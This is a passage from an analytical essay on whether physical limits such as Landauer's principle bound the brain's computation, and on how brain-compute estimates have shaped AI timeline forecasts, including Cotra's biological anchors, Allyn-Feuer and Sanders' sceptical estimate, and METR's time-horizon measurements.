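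Cannell thinks a reliable bit takes about 1 electronvolt (1.6e-19 joules). The Landauer minimum is only about 0.02 electronvolts, but random heat would flip a bit held with so little energy almost half the time. He also thinks a synapse does something like multiply an incoming signal by a stored weight, using analog quantities. These need many charged particles to stand out from the noise, and he estimates that an 8-bit multiplication takes about 6,000 electronvolts. In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, a forum thread that offered money for checks of his claims, he estimates that the brain's wiring alone needs about a watt.

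*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes each of these energy requirements. A reliable bit does need more energy to hold it in place, but a machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, so only the Landauer minimum has to be lost as heat. Physics doesn't require the multiplication to be analog, and a digital one could use less than 0.32 electronvolts, which is enough to erase the 16 bits of its two inputs. Moving information has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using any energy.

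Cannell answered that he meant conventional, irreversible computers, including the brain, and agreed that he should say so more carefully. The objection to his claim is right as a matter of physics, but if the brain can't recover the energy in its signals, Cannell's energy figures might still apply to it.

A commenter in the prize thread raised a simpler objection. Sending one spike across a synapse takes about 10,000 molecules of neurotransmitter and thousands of ions that the cell must then pump back, so the commenter doubted that this could be anywhere near the limit. Cannell replied that the synapse also has to read a stored weight, multiply by it and update it, all with enough particles to overcome noise. The commenter wasn't satisfied, because this doesn't show that the work needs so many particles. I think the objection succeeds against a claim about thermodynamics but is weaker against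 a claim about what cells can build.

The dispute looks as if it should matter a great deal for the bound, but neither side gives a reason to raise it:

- **Yudkowsky's claim:** If the brain uses a million times the minimum energy, its 20 watts pay for about 7e15 bit-erasures' worth of useful work per second. At one FLOP per erasure, the requirement is about 7e15 FLOP/s.
- **Cannell's claim:** At 1 electronvolt per bit, 20 watts is enough for about 1.2e20 erasures per second. At 6,000 electronvolts per multiplication, it is enough for only 2e16 multiplications.
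- **The reply:** The physical limit stays at 7e21 erasures per second, which would allow about 4e20 digital multiplications at 0.32 electronvolts each.

A brain close to Cannell's limit would need fewer FLOP/s than the bound allows, because his limit is much lower. He and Yudkowsky may not disagree much about how much the brain computes. The *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* thread quotes a passage in which Cannell equates 5e21 FLOP/s of graphics chips with about 5 million brains, or 1e15 FLOP/s per brain. He and Yudkowsky do disagree about how much energy another machine could save while doing the same work.

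None of this gives a new independent estimate, because to work out how efficient the brain is, we first need to know how much useful computing it does. Cannell's 2e16 also depends on the assumption that synapses perform 8-bit multiplications, which is close to the one used in the mechanistic method.

### A claim that the brain is almost at the limit

A more recent paper, *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (Ma and Guo, 2025), puts the brain much closer to the Landauer limit. Ma and Guo model the brain as groups of neurons that store information in repeating patterns of activity. They estimate that it performs up to 6.24e18 FLOP/s, which would take at least 2.37 watts. They put the brain's actual use for computing and communication at about 3 watts, only 1.26 times that minimum.

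The result depends heavily on how many bits each operation erases. Ma and Guo assume 128, because a FLOP at their chosen precision takes in two 64-bit numbers. But the operation also produces a 64-bit number, so it needs to erase only 64 bits. With that correction, the brain uses about 2.5 times the minimum. There is also no good reason to think the brain works at 64-bit precision. A study Carlsmith cites found that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits. If each operation erases one bit, as in the limit method, the minimum falls to about 0.02 watts and the brain uses about 160 times that.

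The estimate of 6.24e18 FLOP/s is even harder to accept. Ma and Guo get it from the brain's storage capacity, which they calculate by assuming that neurons can distinguish times 5.4e-44 seconds apart. This is the Planck time, which they take as the physical limit of time, whereas a neuron's membrane responds over about 20 milliseconds. They think the model is supported because their result is close to the Landauer limit, but a different precision or time resolution would have removed the match.

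Even if their number were right, it would be about 1,000 times lower than the bound. Their second estimate, which counts spikes, is 8.6e16 to 1.72e18 FLOP/s. It assumes all 86 billion neurons fire at their maximum rate of 1,000 to 2,000 times per second. If each neuron instead fired once per second, the highest rate in Carlsmith's range, the same calculation would give 9e13 to 9e14 FLOP/s.

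## What part has the bound played in forecasts of AI timelines?

The best-known forecast to draw on Carlsmith's work uses his middle estimate and has almost no use for the bound. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her method goes from the brain to a date in four steps:

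1. The brain does the equivalent of about 1e15 FLOP/s. Cotra assumes that a transformative model built with 2020 methods would need ten times as much, or 1e16 FLOPs per "subjective second", the time in which it handles as much data as a person does in a second.
2. Existing neural networks suggest how many parameters (learned numbers) such a model would have. Her central figure is 3e14.
3. Training takes F × H × K × P^0.8 FLOPs. F is the FLOPs per subjective second, P is the number of parameters, and K is a constant estimated from earlier training runs. H, the horizon, is how many subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse.
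4. Algorithms improve, computing gets cheaper and developers spend more, until someone can afford the training run.

Scott Alexander's review *Biological Anchors* (2022), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the result of the third step at about 1e30 FLOPs times H. With a horizon H of nine hours, or 32,000 seconds, training takes about 3e34 FLOPs. A dollar bought about 1e17 FLOPs in 2020, so the training run would have cost 3e17 dollars, thousands of times the world's annual output.

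The date therefore depends heavily on the trends in the fourth step. According to a summary by the research group Epoch AI, Cotra assumes that better algorithms halve the required compute every two to three years and that the price of computing halves every 2.5 years. Cotra also assumes that after 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest country. On these assumptions, there is a 50% chance that someone can afford the required training run by 2052.

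Cotra calls the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. She uses three ranges for it and adds three other ways to estimate training compute, which makes six "anchors":

| Anchor | Median training FLOPs | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime of brain activity, adjusted upwards | 1e28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
| As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3e33 | 10% |
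| Brain-sized network, horizon of minutes to days | 3e34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of weeks to years | 1e38 | 15% |
| All animal brain activity since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

### Where the bound could enter

This calculation has no term for the bound, and Cotra doesn't mention Landauer's principle when deriving training compute. The bound could only support giving little weight to very high values of F.

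Cotra sets the top of her range differently, using the evolution anchor. She gives a 10% chance that training takes more computation than this anchor, and assumes that in that case nobody develops transformative AI this century. She gives two reasons for not going above 10%. The first is that AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 1e23 FLOPs to train, which is less than animal brains performed in one second of evolutionary history. The second is that evolution was inefficient, because population sizes depended on what habitats could support and survival is a noisy test of intelligence.

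She mentions the possibility that the brain is much more powerful than we think. The bound limits how much more powerful it could be, but is so high that it makes little difference to her forecast. If the brain needed 7e21 FLOP/s, her method would require a model ten times larger, and training it would take about 2e42 FLOPs even with a horizon of one second. That is already 20 times the evolution anchor, so the bound excludes only cases that are out of reach this century under her model.

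### If the brain needed a million times more

If matching the brain took 1e21 FLOP/s instead of 1e15, the delay would depend on how fast effective compute grows. Effective compute is the computing power available for training, adjusted for better algorithms. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a 2023 update of her model, assumed that it would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but the growth measured since has been a factor of 10.7 a year. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025, as Epoch AI lists them, multiply out to a factor of only about 2.5 a year.

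| Yearly growth in effective compute | Delay if training compute rises in proportion | Delay if data needs rise too |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 15 years | 27 years |
| 3.6 times | 11 years | 19 years |
| 10.7 times | 6 years | 10 years |

The last column follows Cotra's formula, in which a model a million times larger also needs about 63,000 times as much data, so training compute rises by nearly eleven orders of magnitude instead of six. The delays are calculated assuming steady growth, but Cotra expects the trends to level off, so the delays could be much longer.

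Running the model would also be a problem. At 1e15 FLOP/s, one copy needs ten V100 chips, which cost about $100,000 in total in 2020, or about $4 an hour if they run at full speed for three years. At 1e21 FLOP/s, one copy would need a million times as many chips and cost about $4 million an hour.

### A ceiling used as a central estimate

Running costs are central to a much more sceptical forecast, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) wrote for an Open Philanthropy essay contest. They estimate a 0.4% chance that AI will be doing nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour by 2043. They get this figure by multiplying ten probabilities, the lowest of which is a 16% chance that running costs fall far enough.

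They estimate that the brain performs 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s and that current hardware is about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain. They expect hardware to improve at most about 100-fold within 15 years. Carlsmith thinks that 1e20 or 1e21 FLOP/s would probably be more than enough, so their central estimate is close to his ceiling.

An upper bound means only that the true number is lower. Suppose someone treats 1e15 and 7e21 as two estimates of the same quantity and takes the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. The result is about 2.6e18, thousands of times higher than 1e15, the only real estimate of the two. Replacing the 7e21 bound with Lloyd's limit of 5e50 operations per second raises the midpoint to about 7e32, although switching to a looser bound shouldn't change the estimate at all.

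Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow for a lot of error, giving an 80% chance that AGI (artificial general intelligence) will need computing power within four orders of magnitude of their brain estimate. But this range, roughly 1e16 to 1e25 FLOP/s, leaves out Carlsmith's central figure and extends to more than 1,000 times the bound. The range is this high partly because they are predicting what early AGI will need, and it may be inefficient. Christiano, in a comment that seems to be about their paper, took them to expect about 1e7 FLOPs for each synapse in the brain. Carlsmith, in his mechanistic method, allows 1 to 100 for each spike that reaches a synapse.

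Their headline claim of a probability under 1% depends on this step, but most of their pessimism comes from the other steps. If it were certain that running costs would fall far enough, their total would rise from 0.4% to 2.5%, and any chance above about 40% for this step would put it over 1%. A lower brain estimate would also make it easier to produce enough chips and power, which they give a 46% chance. If both steps were certain, the total would still be only 5.4%. The other eight steps include a 60% chance that anyone invents the algorithms, a 40% chance that AI can learn faster than people, and a 70% chance of avoiding derailment by war.

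### Can biology tell us when AI will arrive?

Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach in an essay subtitled *The Trick That Never Works*. He distrusted the anchors and expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander's 2022 review illustrates this objection with a Victorian scientist who sees that the moon travels through space and concludes that ships will too once they are as big as the moon.

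The objection applies to the bound as well, because knowing that 7e21 FLOP/s is enough doesn't tell us when anyone will write the software.

One reply is that biological anchors can still narrow the range. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, accepts most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* also uses the brain's computing as an upper bound, and argues for somewhat less than Carlsmith's mechanistic method gives. Yudkowsky complains that such forecasts always put AGI about 30 years away. Cotra's defenders reply that her method would still have pointed to around 2050 if someone had used it in earlier years.

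Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late. Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in 2022, and by early 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, most forecasts ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Alexander finds that progress still came mainly from more computing power and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra had assumed, rather than from the new paradigm Yudkowsky had expected. Cotra's forecasts for spending and computing prices were also close.

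Cotra's main error was to underestimate the rate of algorithmic progress. She assumed about 30% a year, but the measured rate was about 200%. She relied mostly on one study, by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because it seemed a harder target than a simple benchmark. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where researchers have more left to discover. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

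When John Crox reran Davidson's version with Epoch AI's measured trends, the predicted date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. This shows how much the growth rate mattered, but it doesn't confirm the brain estimate, because a higher requirement with faster growth can give the same date. With growth of 10.7 times a year, a tenfold error in training compute moves the date by only about a year.

### What forecasts use now

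Forecasters can now measure what AI systems do and extend the trend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Astral Codex Ten's description of METR's results, by early 2026 models could do most tasks that take people seconds, were progressing through tasks that take hours, and were close to tasks that take a full day.

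Such a trend can be used to forecast a date without estimating the brain's computing power. Astral Codex Ten reports a guess by the AI Futures team, a forecasting group, that AI will start to seriously speed up its own development at a horizon of a few weeks to a few months. A forecaster can then work out when METR's trend would cross that threshold. The weak points are the choice of threshold and the assumption that results on METR's tasks, which are mostly software, carry over to real jobs.

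METR's horizon also differs from Cotra's, which is how much experience a model needs before its training can use the result. She accepted that models trained on short tasks might learn to do long ones, so a model that can do a day's work has not necessarily trained on day-long tasks.

Models that build on Cotra's, including the one Crox reran, still use brain estimates. Landauer's principle plays no part in METR's measurements or in Alexander's account of what went wrong. It did come up in an earlier debate about the evolution anchor, when Ege Erdil calculated that the energy Earth receives from the Sun could support 1e45 FLOPs at the Landauer limit. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) replaced the Landauer limit with the brain's actual energy use per FLOP, which lowered the figure to 6e40. Using the whole body's energy instead gave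 2e40. These figures are more realistic, but they depend on an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s, so they no longer follow from physics alone. Ahuja and Schmidt also thought that biological anchors had become less useful since 2020, because forecasters could extrapolate from current trends instead.

### What current models show about the FLOP/s required

Carlsmith's example of a typical task was solving a complex software problem within an hour. Models now do many tasks of this kind with far less computing power than the bound allows. A single copy running at the bound of 7e21 FLOP/s would need 70 million V100s, or 700,000 chips a hundred times as fast. By comparison, a network that uses a trillion parameters for each word, with two FLOPs per parameter, performs 2e14 FLOP/s when it writes 100 words per second.

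If a model does a task at 2e14 FLOP/s, that much computing power is enough for the task. It may not be enough for everything people can do, such as learning a new job from a few months' experience. Failures are even weaker evidence of how much computing power is needed, because a model may fail for lack of suitable training, memory or better algorithms. METR's time horizons don't show how much is needed either, since they are based on how long tasks take people, and a model may perform any number of operations to complete a task.
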